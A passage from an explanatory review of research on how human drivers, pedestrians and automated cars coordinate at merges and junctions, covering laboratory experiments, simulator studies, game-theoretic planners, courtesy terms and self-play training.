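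In a final test, the researchers linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and had 32 pairs of people meet in 1,280 encounters. They varied how far away the car was when the pedestrian stepped up to the kerb and whether there was a zebra crossing. They told participants to imagine being late for a meeting, so that nobody would be too passive. Both the distance and the crossing affected who went first, and the model predicted these effects well without being fitted to the results, although the researchers excluded versions in which the simulated people got stuck and never moved.

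This model is an alternative to the simple payoff model but not to game theory as a whole. Its drivers and pedestrians still choose what seems best for them, and they predict each other's actions partly from what would be best for the other person. Markkula and colleagues accept that a different theory, perhaps one based on rules of thumb, could explain the same behaviour. The details may not apply to merging, because two drivers are more evenly matched than a driver and a pedestrian.

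### Spinners, leaders and a disputed cat

A message from someone outside the encounter might also help people settle on one equilibrium. McAdams and Nadler tested this in their laboratory game of chicken with 103 students, eight of whom delivered messages instead of playing. Players earned $1 each if both chose the cautious action and lost $1 each if both chose the aggressive one. If they chose differently, the aggressive player earned $2 and the other player earned nothing. Players made about nine choices, each against a different anonymous opponent.

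In some sessions, the experimenter spun a spinner that pointed to one of the two pure equilibria before each round. In others, a student leader wrote a recommendation on a blackboard. The researchers picked some leaders by drawing lots and others by their scores in a quiz about a recent election. They told players that they could ignore the recommendations.

| Source of the message | Players who chose the recommended action |
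|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lot | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

The 51% baseline is how often players happened to choose the action that the other groups' message would have recommended. Even an obviously random spinner changed people's choices, although one player in each pair stood to lose from following it. The quiz-chosen leader had a clearly larger effect than the spinner, but the difference between the two kinds of leader could easily be due to chance. Players also came to see following the message as fair, and they particularly disapproved of opponents who played aggressively after being told not to.

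These percentages are for individual players, but coordination depends on both. If each player followed the message independently at the average rate, both would follow it about 42% of the time with the spinner and 58% with the quiz-chosen leader, compared with 26% by chance.

Even when a quiz chose the leader, 24% of players did not follow, which would be too many on the road. In this laboratory game, acting aggressively is the better choice as long as the other player is less than 50% likely to do the same. In the merge game, that limit is only 3.9%. But a driver facing a signal to wait has much more to lose by disobeying than a student with a dollar at stake.

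The spinner also had nothing to do with law, so McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, tried a story in which a legal rule favoured one side. They asked participants to imagine claiming the same cat as a stranger, and to choose between insisting and giving in. Some participants read that an old court case made the stranger the owner, but that a lawsuit would cost too much and the police would not get involved. They analysed responses from the 361 people who had correctly answered three questions about the instructions.

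People might give in because they respect the law, so the researchers used two versions of the dispute. In the first, a game of chicken, each person lost the equivalent of $200 if both insisted, while someone who gave in to an insistent stranger got $0. In the second, each person gained $50 if both insisted, so insisting was better whatever the stranger did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Respect for the law could affect choices in both versions, but expectations about the stranger should matter only in the game of chicken. The legal rule made people more likely to give in in the game of chicken, but not in the other version.

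The comparison supports the idea that a rule can work by changing what people expect of each other. This idea fits merging better than queue-jumping, because a queue-jumper gains by pushing in no matter what others do. But the participants answered questions about an imaginary pet, and none of them lost anything by insisting.

### Playing sequential chicken with people

In the sequential chicken model, two players approach the same point and repeatedly choose between two speeds. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) summarises laboratory trials in which Camara and colleagues asked pedestrians to play this game. They used the players' choices to estimate the ratio of the value of avoiding a collision to the value of saving time. In the merge game, where a crash is as bad as losing 100 seconds, this ratio is 100 if we measure time in seconds.

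Such trials can show how cautiously people play the game, but not whether they treat an ordinary street as the same game, because the researchers gave them the rules. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes a more realistic controlled experiment, in which people interacted with a physical automated vehicle. It reports that the sequential chicken model can explain how they behaved.

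However, a good fit does not rule out other explanations, since the psychological model of Markkula and colleagues also predicts who will cross first. A more basic problem is that pedestrians in sequential chicken wait because the car might hit them, while participants in a controlled experiment can assume that nobody will let that happen. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how well the threat of a collision would work.

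### An automated car that is hard to read

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) compared merges between two people with merges between a person and an automated car. Twenty people took part in ten pairs, wearing virtual-reality headsets that gave them a driver's view. They joined a motorway from a slip road in half the runs and were already on the motorway in the other half. The automated car's planning program predicted how a human driver would respond to the car.

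The researchers told participants that they would meet only each other, but the other car was automated in half of each person's 40 test runs. The automated cars were green and grey and the human-driven ones yellow and blue, but nobody explained the colours.

Collisions occurred in 1% of the human–human runs and 3% of the human–automated runs, a difference that was not statistically significant. When participants were on the motorway, the other car merged in front of them about as often whether it was automated or driven by a person. When they were on the slip road, they merged in front of the automated car less often than in front of a person. Judged only by collisions and which car went first, the automated car did nearly as well as a human driver.

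The other measurements were less favourable. Eye tracking showed that participants looked longer at the other car when it was automated. They could report how safe they felt by pressing buttons on the steering wheel, and fewer reported feeling safe at the end of a merge with the automated car. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 said they had noticed differences between the cars of different colours. One complained that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and others described sudden changes of speed. Seven of the 13 said they had become more cautious, and five said they had tried to get ahead of the unpredictable cars.

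The merge game leaves out this extra effort because its payoffs depend only on who goes and who yields. Two encounters can end in the same order even though one took much more watching and guessing. The results also suggest that people normally avoid that effort by using the other car's speed to judge what its driver means to do, but this car's speed kept changing.

The experiment tested only one program, which the researchers had to retune for their simulator, so other automated cars might be easier to understand. Participants had to turn their heads in a heavy headset to see behind them because the virtual cars had no mirrors. The mirrors were missing with both kinds of partner, but this may have made a confusing car more tiring to watch. The final questionnaire asked about colours, which may have prompted people to remember differences.

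### Cars that always yield, never yield or respond

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed an experiment in which researchers varied an automated car's driving style. In a virtual-reality simulator, fifty drivers from New York City approached a crossroads with yield signs. The automated car matched their speed so that both would arrive at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded and another never did. A third, which the researchers call contingent, chose whether to yield based on the human-driven car's behaviour, using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

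The table shows the percentage of runs in which each car went first, grouped by who had the right of way. These percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Automated car's style | Human first when the automated car had priority | Human first when priority was unclear | Human first when the human had priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Contingent | 45% | 60% | 69% |
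| Always yields | 72% | 73% | 81% |

Drivers almost always let the unyielding car go first, even when they had the right of way. The merge game predicts this, because the right of way helps a driver little if the other car will go anyway. With the contingent car, having the right of way made drivers considerably more likely to go first. However, the right-of-way rule may have affected the car's choices as well as the drivers', because the car's neural network had learned from human drivers.

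The car that always yielded still went first in about a quarter of its runs. Presumably the human driver had hesitated too, and the car moved off once the way was clear. A yielding car therefore avoids a double yield only if the other driver notices that it is yielding and goes first.

Broaddus and colleagues then estimated response maps, formulas that use both cars' recent positions to predict how hard a driver will accelerate or brake. Unlike a best response, a response map describes what drivers do without assuming it is best for them. The formulas use three seconds of movement and allow half a second for the driver to react. The researchers had enough data for 31 combinations of driving style, road layout and order of passing.

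In 19 of these, drivers behaved as one would expect, braking as the automated car approached, waiting while it crossed and then accelerating. Some responses depended on the car's driving style. In one layout, drivers braked for the yielding and contingent cars that crossed ahead of them, but accelerated behind the unyielding one because it cleared the junction quickly.

The researchers judge that the formulas fit well because the average squared error was below 1 in every case, out of a possible 4. This is a very easy test because they measured acceleration and braking on a scale from −1 to 1, so even a formula that always predicted 0 could not have an error above 1. The counts of who went first are stronger evidence that people adapted to the car than the maps are.

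### When drivers only think a car is automated

The drivers in these two experiments responded to how automated cars moved, but people may also treat a car differently because of what they believe about it. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* reports a field test in the Netherlands in which 18 participants drove real cars in a controlled environment. They encountered an ordinary car and one that appeared to be automated but had a human driver, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz study.

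Participants were willing to move into significantly smaller gaps in front of the supposedly automated car, and they left less space after overtaking it. When the researchers told them good things about how the car behaved, they trusted it more and came closer to it. The paper warns that human drivers might exploit automated cars, as the argument about cars that always yield suggests.

This may be consistent with the 2025 merging study, even though people on the slip road in that study were less willing to merge in front of an automated car. The Dutch participants thought they knew what kind of car they were facing, while those in the merging study had to judge an unlabelled car by its erratic movements. Both groups may have reasoned the same way, going ahead when they expected the other car to yield and holding back when they couldn't tell.

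Because a person drove the "automated" car, the smaller gaps reflect the effect of the label and any difference in how the hidden driver drove. They are not evidence of how people respond to automated driving itself. The effect could also fade or grow as people gain experience, and studying that change requires observing automated cars that people meet in ordinary traffic.

### How much carries over to the road

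Nobody in the simulators could get hurt. In Siebinga and colleagues' experiment, about one run in 35 ended in a collision, a far higher rate than on real motorways. When a crash means only a 20-second wait, people can go ahead with much more doubt about what the other driver will do. The experiments therefore probably understate how readily drivers yield and how often both drivers yield to each other, and they are poor evidence of how much risk people will accept on a real road.

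The samples were also small and young, with an average age of about 25 in both merging experiments and 27.5 at the New York crossroads. Older drivers, or drivers from places with other customs, might read the same movement differently. Strangers on the road usually interact only once, but participants who were paired with each other did so repeatedly, except in McAdams and Nadler's experiment, where no student faced the same opponent twice.

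These limits matter less for the finding that people coordinate through motion. The nine pairs in the merging simulator had no priority rule, no way to talk and no consistent left or right, yet they usually began with compatible moves. In half of the unequal arrangements, the only disagreements about the order were collisions. More danger is unlikely to reverse that pattern, because it would give drivers a stronger reason to let the car in front go first. The pedestrians who waited for a car to slow down, and the New York drivers who gave up their priority to a car that kept coming, were also responding to the other vehicle's motion.

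Motion also has an advantage over the spinner and the blackboard. A message doesn't change the players' positions or payoffs, so each still has to wonder whether the other will follow it. A driver who speeds up or brakes changes who will arrive first. The other driver can see this, and with every metre it becomes harder for either of them to switch to the opposite plan.

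## Driving programs that anticipate other drivers' reactions

People respond to how a car moves, so an automated car can influence who goes first as well as predict it. Many driving programs ignore this influence. They predict where other cars will go, treat those predictions as fixed, and plan a path that keeps out of the way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues argue in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016) that this tends to make a car defensive and hard for others to read.

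Suppose an automated car is merging and the through driver has kept a steady speed so far. If the car's program predicts that the driver will continue at that speed, the car will yield and lose 2 seconds. But perhaps the driver has kept a steady speed only because nobody has tried to merge yet, and would slow down for a car that clearly moved first. The prediction is then right only if the automated car holds back. To account for this, the program needs a model of how the other driver's actions depend on the car's own. The simplest such model assumes that the other driver always makes a best response.

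### Planning around a best response

Sadigh and colleagues treated the encounter as a leader-follower game in which the automated car leads. For each plan *a* the car could follow, the program finds the human driver's best response, *b*(*a*), the plan that gives the human the highest reward if the car follows *a*. It then chooses the *a* that gives the car the highest reward when the human follows *b*(*a*). This is a nested optimisation, because the program has to solve the human's problem to evaluate each of the car's plans.

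The leader in the merge game uses the same calculation and goes, because the follower will yield. For a driving program, the actions are steering and acceleration over a short period. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that plans one second ahead, carries out the first tenth of a second of that plan and then plans again.

The human's reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as speed, smoothness and distance from other cars. The researchers learned the weights using inverse reinforcement learning, which finds rewards that would make people's recorded driving likely. In a common version of this method, one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. If drivers brake gently nine times as often as they brake hard in the same situation, gentle braking must be worth about 2.2 units more.

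Many different rewards can explain the same recordings, as with the payoffs that researchers estimate from merges. This matters less here because the program only needs rewards that correctly predict how the driver will respond.

The assumptions about how the driver responds are more questionable. As Bansal and colleagues explain, the model assumes that the human knows the automated car's whole plan and treats it as fixed. A real driver sees only how the car has moved so far. The model also assumes that the human does not try to influence the car in return. The plan may fail if the human also expects to lead. In Geary and colleagues' simulations, two cars that both tried to lead almost never finished safely.

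The planner produced some recognisable driving tactics that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of a human to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes to make them move to a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly so that the human would go first. However, the researchers had chosen some of the goals behind these tactics. Bansal and colleagues point out that the car's reward included a penalty for the human's squared speed, so slowing the human down directly increased the car's reward.

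In user studies, people drove the human-controlled car, and their reactions suggested that the automated car could change their driving as planned. Sadigh's later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. However, drivers who met such cars every day might learn not to yield to them.

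An automated car can also use its movements to find out what kind of driver it has met. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the planner to test a driver's style or attention. At a junction, the car inched forward to see whether it could go. This worked significantly better than passive observation for estimating the driver's style.

The merge game shows why inching forward can be worthwhile. Suppose the program estimates an 80% chance that the other driver will yield. The car would lose an average of 20 seconds by going and 3.6 seconds by yielding, so it should yield. Now suppose it can spend half a second inching forward to see what the driver does. It can then go if the driver yields and wait otherwise, for an average loss of 0.9 seconds, including the half second. This assumes that the car can still stop safely after inching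 forward and that the driver's reaction is easy to read.

Nested optimisation also takes computing time. In the experiments in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), planning took about four times as long when the program assumed the human driver would respond optimally as when it used a naive prediction. The paper proposes switching between models of the driver to save time.

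### Looking further ahead

A program that plans only a second ahead can reject a manoeuvre whose benefit comes later. Suppose speeding up to merge causes discomfort as bad as losing 1 second, but saves 2 seconds of delay later. If that saving falls outside the planning period, the program counts only the discomfort, and the car does not merge.

*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with a two-level planner. The upper, strategic level solves a much longer game with a simpler description of the cars' movements. In this feedback game, a strategy specifies an action for every situation that could arise instead of fixing a path in advance, so both players can keep responding to each other, as in sequential chicken. Solving the game gives a value for each position.

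The lower, tactical level plans the next moments with a detailed model of how the cars move. It scores each short path by adding the rewards along it to the strategic value of the position where it ends. In the example above, speeding up scores −1 for discomfort and leads to a position worth 0. Staying put scores 0 at first but leads to a position worth −2. The program now speeds up, even though it still plans only a second in detail.

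Fisac and colleagues compared this two-level planner with its tactical level alone in three simulated scenarios. In an easier merge, both planners moved in front of the human-driven car, but the two-level planner did so faster. In a harder merge, both overtook the human, but only the two-level planner changed lanes. When the automated car started behind the human in the same lane, the tactical planner accelerated, then braked and stayed behind.

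The researchers counted a manoeuvre as successful if the automated car overtook the human driver and merged in front. This measures whether the car achieves its goal, but not what the human driver loses. One of the planner's tactics was to tailgate the human driver and overtake if they changed lanes. This may well work, but few people would want an automated car to do it to them.

### Making the car more courteous

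Sun and colleagues argue that selfish goals did little harm while automated cars only kept out of people's way, but that a program with the same goals cuts in and pushes forward at junctions once it can predict how people will react. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which uses the nested method to improve traffic flow, acknowledges that a car pursuing its own reward can implicitly manipulate human drivers.

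Sun and colleagues addressed this by making the car account for the inconvenience it causes. The car minimises its own cost plus *λ* times a courtesy term, where *λ* sets how courteous it is. The courtesy term is the human driver's cost under the car's plan minus their cost in some alternative situation, or zero if this difference is negative. The term therefore penalises plans that make the human worse off than in the alternative, but does not reward plans that make them better off. The researchers justify this with prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people give losses more weight than gains.

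The result then depends on which alternative is used for comparison. Sun and colleagues considered three alternatives, and the table applies them to the merge game. The automated car is merging, and if it goes, the human yields and loses 2 seconds.

| Alternative situation | Human's loss in the alternative | Inconvenience if the automated car goes |
|---|---|---|
| The automated car is not there | 0 | 2 |
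| The automated car does whatever is best for the human | 0 | 2 |
| The automated car carries on as before | 2 | 0 |

With either of the first two alternatives, the car's penalty is 2*λ* for going and 2 for yielding, so it yields if *λ* is above 1. With the last, going doesn't inconvenience the human, who would have had to yield to the oncoming car anyway, so the car goes first no matter how much weight it gives to courtesy.

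The same thing happened in Sun and colleagues' simulations when a human driver wanted to turn right into the path of an automated car going straight. The courteous car let the human go first under either of the first two alternatives, but went first itself when the alternative was to keep driving as before. A programmer's definition of courtesy can therefore decide who has priority, even though it appears to be only about politeness.

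A courteous car could still go first. In one simulated lane change, a selfish car cut in so closely that the human had to brake. As *λ* increased, the car still merged in front but left a larger gap, until the human no longer had to slow down. When the human was driving slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. An advantage of this model over the merge game, which has only two actions, is that a car can reduce the harm it does without giving up its place.

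High values of *λ* produced stranger behaviour. In another scenario, an obstacle forced the automated car to use the oncoming lane, where a human was approaching. The automated car backed up to stop a third car behind it from getting in the human's way, and continued only after the human had passed. Its courtesy did not apply to the third car, which had no human driver. Sun and colleagues accept that backing up like this may not be practical on a real road.

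To test whether people are courteous too, the researchers used 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80, the motorway in Arbis and Dixit's study. They used 100 of these to learn two sets of weights, one with the courtesy term and one without, and then planned paths for the other 53 with each set. The paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the car behind than those planned without it.

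Adding a term nearly always improves the fit to the data used for learning, so the improvement on the 53 examples not used for learning is more convincing. But the learned weights are hard to interpret as real preferences. Adding the courtesy term reduced the weight on keeping to the desired speed by a factor of about 100 and increased the weight on smooth acceleration by a similar factor, both relative to the weight on reaching the new lane. The two sets of weights differ too much to both describe what the same drivers care about.

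Inconvenience is also harder to measure than a best response, because drivers' choices don't show how much they mind being cut off. The size of the courtesy term therefore depends heavily on the formula the researchers chose. Sun and colleagues say that *λ* is difficult to set, and that copying human drivers may not give the behaviour we want from a car. They also studied courtesy towards only one person at a time.

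### Giving weight to the other driver's payoff

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), let every driver in the game care about the others. They express this concern as an angle, *φ*, using a measure from psychology called social value orientation. A driver maximizes cos(*φ*) times their own reward plus sin(*φ*) times the other driver's. An egoistic driver at 0° ignores the other's reward, a prosocial driver at 45° weighs both equally, and an altruistic driver at 90° considers only the other's. A competitive driver at −45° wants to do better than the other.

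Suppose yielding would delay a driver by 3 seconds and save the other driver 2. The driver yields only if 2 sin(*φ*) is greater than 3 cos(*φ*), which requires an angle above about 56°. A prosocial driver would not yield, because yielding would increase the total delay. If yielding delayed the driver by 2 seconds and saved the other driver 3, an angle above about 34° would be enough.

Concern for others does not solve the merge game, though. The table shows what happens when both drivers have the same angle.

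| Angle | What each driver prefers | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 90° (altruistic) | That the other go first | Either order of passing |
| 45° (prosocial) | Either order equally | Either order of passing |
| 0° (egoistic) | To go first | Either order of passing |
| −45° (competitive) | To lose less than the other | Both go |

Two prosocial drivers no longer have a conflict, but they still need some way to settle who goes first. So do two altruists, who have a new conflict because each would rather wait for the other.

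Two competitive drivers at exactly −45° play a zero-sum game, since each one's lead is the other's deficit. They crash because losing 100 seconds each leaves neither behind the other, while yielding puts a driver 2 seconds behind. This takes extreme spite, since a driver whose angle is above about −44.4° would still yield to someone who was certain to go.

Schwarting and colleagues wanted to avoid deciding in advance which driver leads, so they looked for a Nash equilibrium. One way to find one is iterative best response, in which the program repeatedly updates each driver's plan to be the best response to the others' latest plans. If the plans stop changing, they form an equilibrium. This can take too many steps for a moving car, so the researchers rewrote the drivers' separate problems as a single one that a computer can solve faster. (When there are several equilibria, the program also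 needs a way to choose one.)

The program estimates another driver's angle by predicting how they would move at various angles and choosing the angle whose prediction best matches what they do. In one simulation, where the other driver's true angle was 80°, the estimate became accurate as the automated car neared the end of its lane. It was poor before that, while the cars were far apart, and worsened again after the merge, because a driver's movements show little about their concern for others when they have no reason to respond to anyone.

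The researchers tested their predictions on 92 recorded motorway merges. The baseline treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. The table shows the mean squared errors in the cars' predicted relative positions, as a share of the baseline's error.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| No interaction (baseline) | 1.00 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.95 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each encounter | 0.82 |
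| Game with an angle updated during the encounter | 0.75 |

The paper's headline figure, the 25% reduction in the last row, is for squared error and corresponds to a reduction of about 13% in distance. Treating the merge as a game contributed only 5 of the 25 percentage points, and adding the angle contributed the rest. The results are therefore fairly weak evidence that drivers reason strategically, and stronger evidence that a program should adjust its predictions to each driver.

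It is also unclear whether the angle measures a driver's concern for others. In one of the recorded merges, the driver in the through lane appeared egoistic at first, more prosocial a few seconds later while dropping back, and egoistic again once the other car had merged. People's attitudes to strangers probably don't change that fast. The angle may partly reflect that a car has started to slow down, which would improve the next prediction whatever the reason for slowing.

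Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But merging drivers may look more competitive because they are running out of road. Siebinga and colleagues made a similar argument about studies that label drivers courteous or rude.

### Starting from learned predictions

Modern prediction programs learn how cars usually move by training on large collections of recorded traffic. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines such a program with iterative best response. Its planner, Bayesian Iterative Best Response (BIBeR), takes other drivers' possible plans from the prediction program instead of generating them itself.

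At each moment, the prediction program gives five possible four-second paths for every nearby car, with a probability for each. A separate program proposes 128 paths for the automated car. BIBeR scores every path for progress and comfort, with penalties for colliding with another car's likely paths or coming too close to them. It then increases the weight of the better paths, first for the automated car and then for the others, and repeats this ten times without changing the paths.

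A confidence value between 0 and 1 controls how quickly the weights of another car's paths change. In each round, the planner multiplies a path's weight by *e*^(*cR*), where *R* is the path's score and *c* is the confidence. If one path scores a point more than another in all ten rounds, its odds relative to the other path grow by a factor of about 22,000 at a confidence of 1, but only 2.7 at a confidence of 0.1.

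The planner updates its confidence in the game's prediction by checking whether the other driver's movements fit that prediction or the original one better. Suppose the confidence starts at 50%, and the driver's next movement is three times as likely under the game's prediction as under the original. By Bayes' rule, the confidence rises to 75%, and a second such movement raises it to 90%. If the driver does not react as the game predicts, the confidence falls and the planner relies more on the original prediction, which usually makes the car more cautious.

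Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR in simulated scenarios, including 30 difficult lane changes. The most informative comparison is with SPDM, which supplies BIBeR's 128 paths. SPDM can also choose a path itself, but it assumes other cars will keep their current velocity. The simulated traffic followed either simple rules for keeping a distance or a model that had learned more human-like behaviour. Higher scores are better.

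| Planner | Lane changes, rule-based traffic | Lane changes, learned traffic | Routine driving, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDM | 84.07 | 63.40 | 88.53 |
| BIBeR | 81.17 | 70.03 | 87.36 |

BIBeR did clearly better at lane changes in the more human-like traffic, by 11% according to Distelzweig and colleagues. It did worse in rule-based traffic, where a version that first discarded unsafe-looking paths scored 84.53, barely more than SPDM. BIBeR was also slightly worse in routine driving. Anticipating reactions therefore seems to help when other cars react much as predicted and there is something to negotiate. The main result comes from only 30 scenarios, and all the drivers were simulated.

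BIBeR also did worse with a prediction program that forecasts all the cars' paths together than with one that forecasts each path separately, even though real drivers react to each other. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that a joint forecast already fixes how the encounter will end, perhaps with the automated car going second. With separate forecasts, BIBeR can choose the outcome that suits the automated car best. This helps the car's passengers, but the planner has no courtesy term to limit how much it disadvantages anyone else.

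### Learning by driving against copies

A program can also learn how others react without a separate model of them. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In self-play, the same program controls all the cars, so the traffic around each car changes as the program learns.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving program this way for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow, without recordings of human driving. The simulator produced 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. The trained program achieved the best results to date on three independent benchmarks and outperformed earlier programs in scenarios recorded from real traffic. In a long simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

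*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports the same kind of result, with more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road in a self-play evaluation. The same program drove the other cars in that test, so they all had the same habits. The figure shows that copies of the program coordinate extremely well with each other, but it doesn't measure how often the program would misread a person.

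The 2026 paper also describes an attempt to build on Gigaflow's approach with other software, with the eventual aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting programs performed worse than the original. This suggests that the method is not easy to transfer, but it does not refute the earlier result, because the researchers had made major changes to the training.

### When self-play learns the wrong convention

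Self-play has been very successful in games such as Go, but Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) explain in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* why that success may not carry over to driving. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria are equally good for a player, and a strategy from one works just as well against a strategy from another. If self-play reaches any equilibrium, no opponent can exploit the strategy it has learned.

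The merge game has no such guarantee. One training run could end with through cars always going first, and another with merging cars always going first. Each program does well against its own copies. But if a merging car from the second run meets a through car from the first, both go and crash. Self-play is therefore less reliable for driving because driving is non-zero-sum.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained ten simulated agents to move around a grid. Each could see only its surroundings, and earned 1 point for reaching a goal but lost 5 for hitting another agent. The researchers had to introduce the collision penalty gradually, because otherwise the agents could learn never to move, a version of the freezing robot problem. In some of the 20 training runs the agents learned to keep left, and in others to keep right. When the researchers put an agent that had learned one convention among nine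 that had learned the other, it earned much less.

To fix this, they showed the program a few examples of what the existing group does. During training, the program earns its usual reward and also receives a score that rises with the probability it gives to the actions in the examples. If a driver in an example keeps right, a program that would do so half the time scores −0.69 for that example, and one that would do so 99% of the time scores −0.01. This score pushes the program towards the group's convention, while it learns everything else about driving from the simulation.

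Twenty examples, two for each agent, were enough for the program to learn which side of the road to drive on. A program that only imitated the same 20 examples drove badly. Imitation requires data about every kind of situation, but the first program needed the examples only to show which of two conventions the group used.

The method also worked in a game where self-play alone almost always ends at a poor equilibrium. Two agents could each collect a plant for 1 point, or earn 5 points each by reaching a stag at the same moment. Early in training, neither agent hunts well, so hunting earns them little and both learn to collect plants instead. Ordinary self-play never found the hunting equilibrium, but with a moderate number of examples from agents that hunted, the program often learned to hunt with them.

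Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that the group already follows a stable convention from which nobody gains by departing. Driving on the left or right fits this assumption. At a merge, however, drivers disagree about who should go first, and customs can vary from one town to the next. A few examples from one place could teach a car to expect courtesy that drivers elsewhere do not offer. Lerer and Peysakhovich left games with partly conflicting interests to future work.

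More recent projects have tried to make self-play produce human-like driving on a larger scale. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that programs trained only to maximize reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Its method rewards the program during self-play for acting as a large model of human driving would. The resulting program performed about as well as the best ones trained by imitation. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, also draw on human driving, adding a small amount of human data to self-play. Eugene Vinitsky, a coauthor, had also worked on the Gigaflow program, which used no human driving data.

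Recordings are more useful for teaching a program human conventions than for testing whether it has learned them. A recorded driver replayed in a simulator follows the same path whatever the automated car does. A program that cuts in at the wrong moment may therefore cause a collision that a person would have avoided, and one that waits for the recorded driver to react will get no response.

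## How driving programs compute several equilibria and choose among them

A program trained by self-play can learn a convention that the drivers around it do not follow. Programs that calculate an equilibrium while driving have a similar problem, because a merge has at least two equilibria and finding one does not show which one the other driver is following.

### Two cars as a trajectory game

In a trajectory game, each player chooses a whole path over time instead of a single action. A car's state is its position, heading and speed, and its controls are its acceleration and turning rate. The dynamics are the equations that describe how the state changes under those controls. A car with speed *v* and heading *θ* moves along the road at *v* cos *θ* and across it at *v* sin *θ*. In each 0.1-second step, a car travelling straight ahead at 10 metres per second moves 1 metre, and accelerating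 at 2 metres per second squared adds 0.2 metres per second to its speed. To plan three seconds ahead, a program has to choose 30 accelerations and 30 turning rates for each car.

Each car tries to minimise the sum of three terms over all the steps: the squared distance from where it wants to be, the square of its controls (which favours gentle driving), and a penalty for being close to the other car. In *ALGAMES*, Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021) also impose a constraint that both cars share. They draw a circle of radius *r* around each car and require the centres to stay at least 2*r* apart, so each car's path limits which paths the other can take. The cars are in equilibrium if neither can reduce its own total by switching to another collision-free path while the other car's path stays the same. The program calculates both paths, so the other car's path serves as a prediction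 of what that car will do.

Trajectory games have two kinds of equilibrium. In an open-loop equilibrium, each car's full sequence of controls is a best response to the other car's sequence. For example, a car might brake at 2 metres per second squared for one second, whatever happens in the meantime. In a feedback equilibrium, each car follows a rule that sets its controls in every situation, as in Fisac and colleagues' two-level planner.

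Only a feedback equilibrium takes into account how the other car would react to a change of plan. In an open-loop equilibrium, a car treats the other's path as fixed, so it has no reason to inch forward to influence the other driver. Frequent replanning partly makes up for this. ALGAMES computes open-loop equilibria, but in simulations it updated its plan more than 60 times a second, so the car could respond to what had already happened.

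### How a program finds an equilibrium

Most trajectory games are too complicated to solve directly, but linear-quadratic games are an exception. In these games, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the controls, and costs are quadratic. A player's best response is then a linear function of the other's choice, so finding an equilibrium only requires solving linear equations.

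Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, give a one-step example. Two players start at position 0 on a line and choose velocities *v*₁ and *v*₂ for one second. Player 1 wants to reach position 1 and player 2 wants to reach −1. Both also want to avoid moving fast and to end up 0.5 apart. Player 1's cost is ½(*v*₁ − 1)² + ½*v*₁² + (*v*₁ − *v*₂ − 0.5)², and player 2's is ½(*v*₂ + 1)² + ½*v*₂² plus the same last term. At a player's best response, no small change in velocity reduces that player's cost. This gives the equations 4*v*₁ − 2*v*₂ = 2 and −2*v*₁ + 4*v*₂ = −2, whose solution is *v*₁ = 1/3 and *v*₂ = −1/3.

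A real car's motion is not linear, because steering changes the direction in which it moves. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, get around this by solving a series of linear-quadratic games. Their program repeats four steps:

1. Simulate the cars' current strategies to get a path for each car. In the first round, the strategies are a starting guess.
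2. Approximate the game near those paths, using linear equations for the motion and quadratic costs.
3. Solve the approximate game exactly, working backwards from the last time step.
4. Move the strategies part of the way towards that solution, and stop once the paths barely change.

After each round, a car's control at time *t* is *û*(*t*) − *P*(*t*)*δ*(*t*) − *ηα*(*t*). *û* is the control from the previous round, *δ* is how far the state has strayed from the previous path, and *P* sets how strongly the car corrects for this. The term *α* contains the change calculated from the approximate game, and *η* is the fraction of that change the program adopts. Adopting all of it often fails because the approximation is accurate only near the previous path. The researchers found that a small fixed *η*, such as 0.01, usually works.

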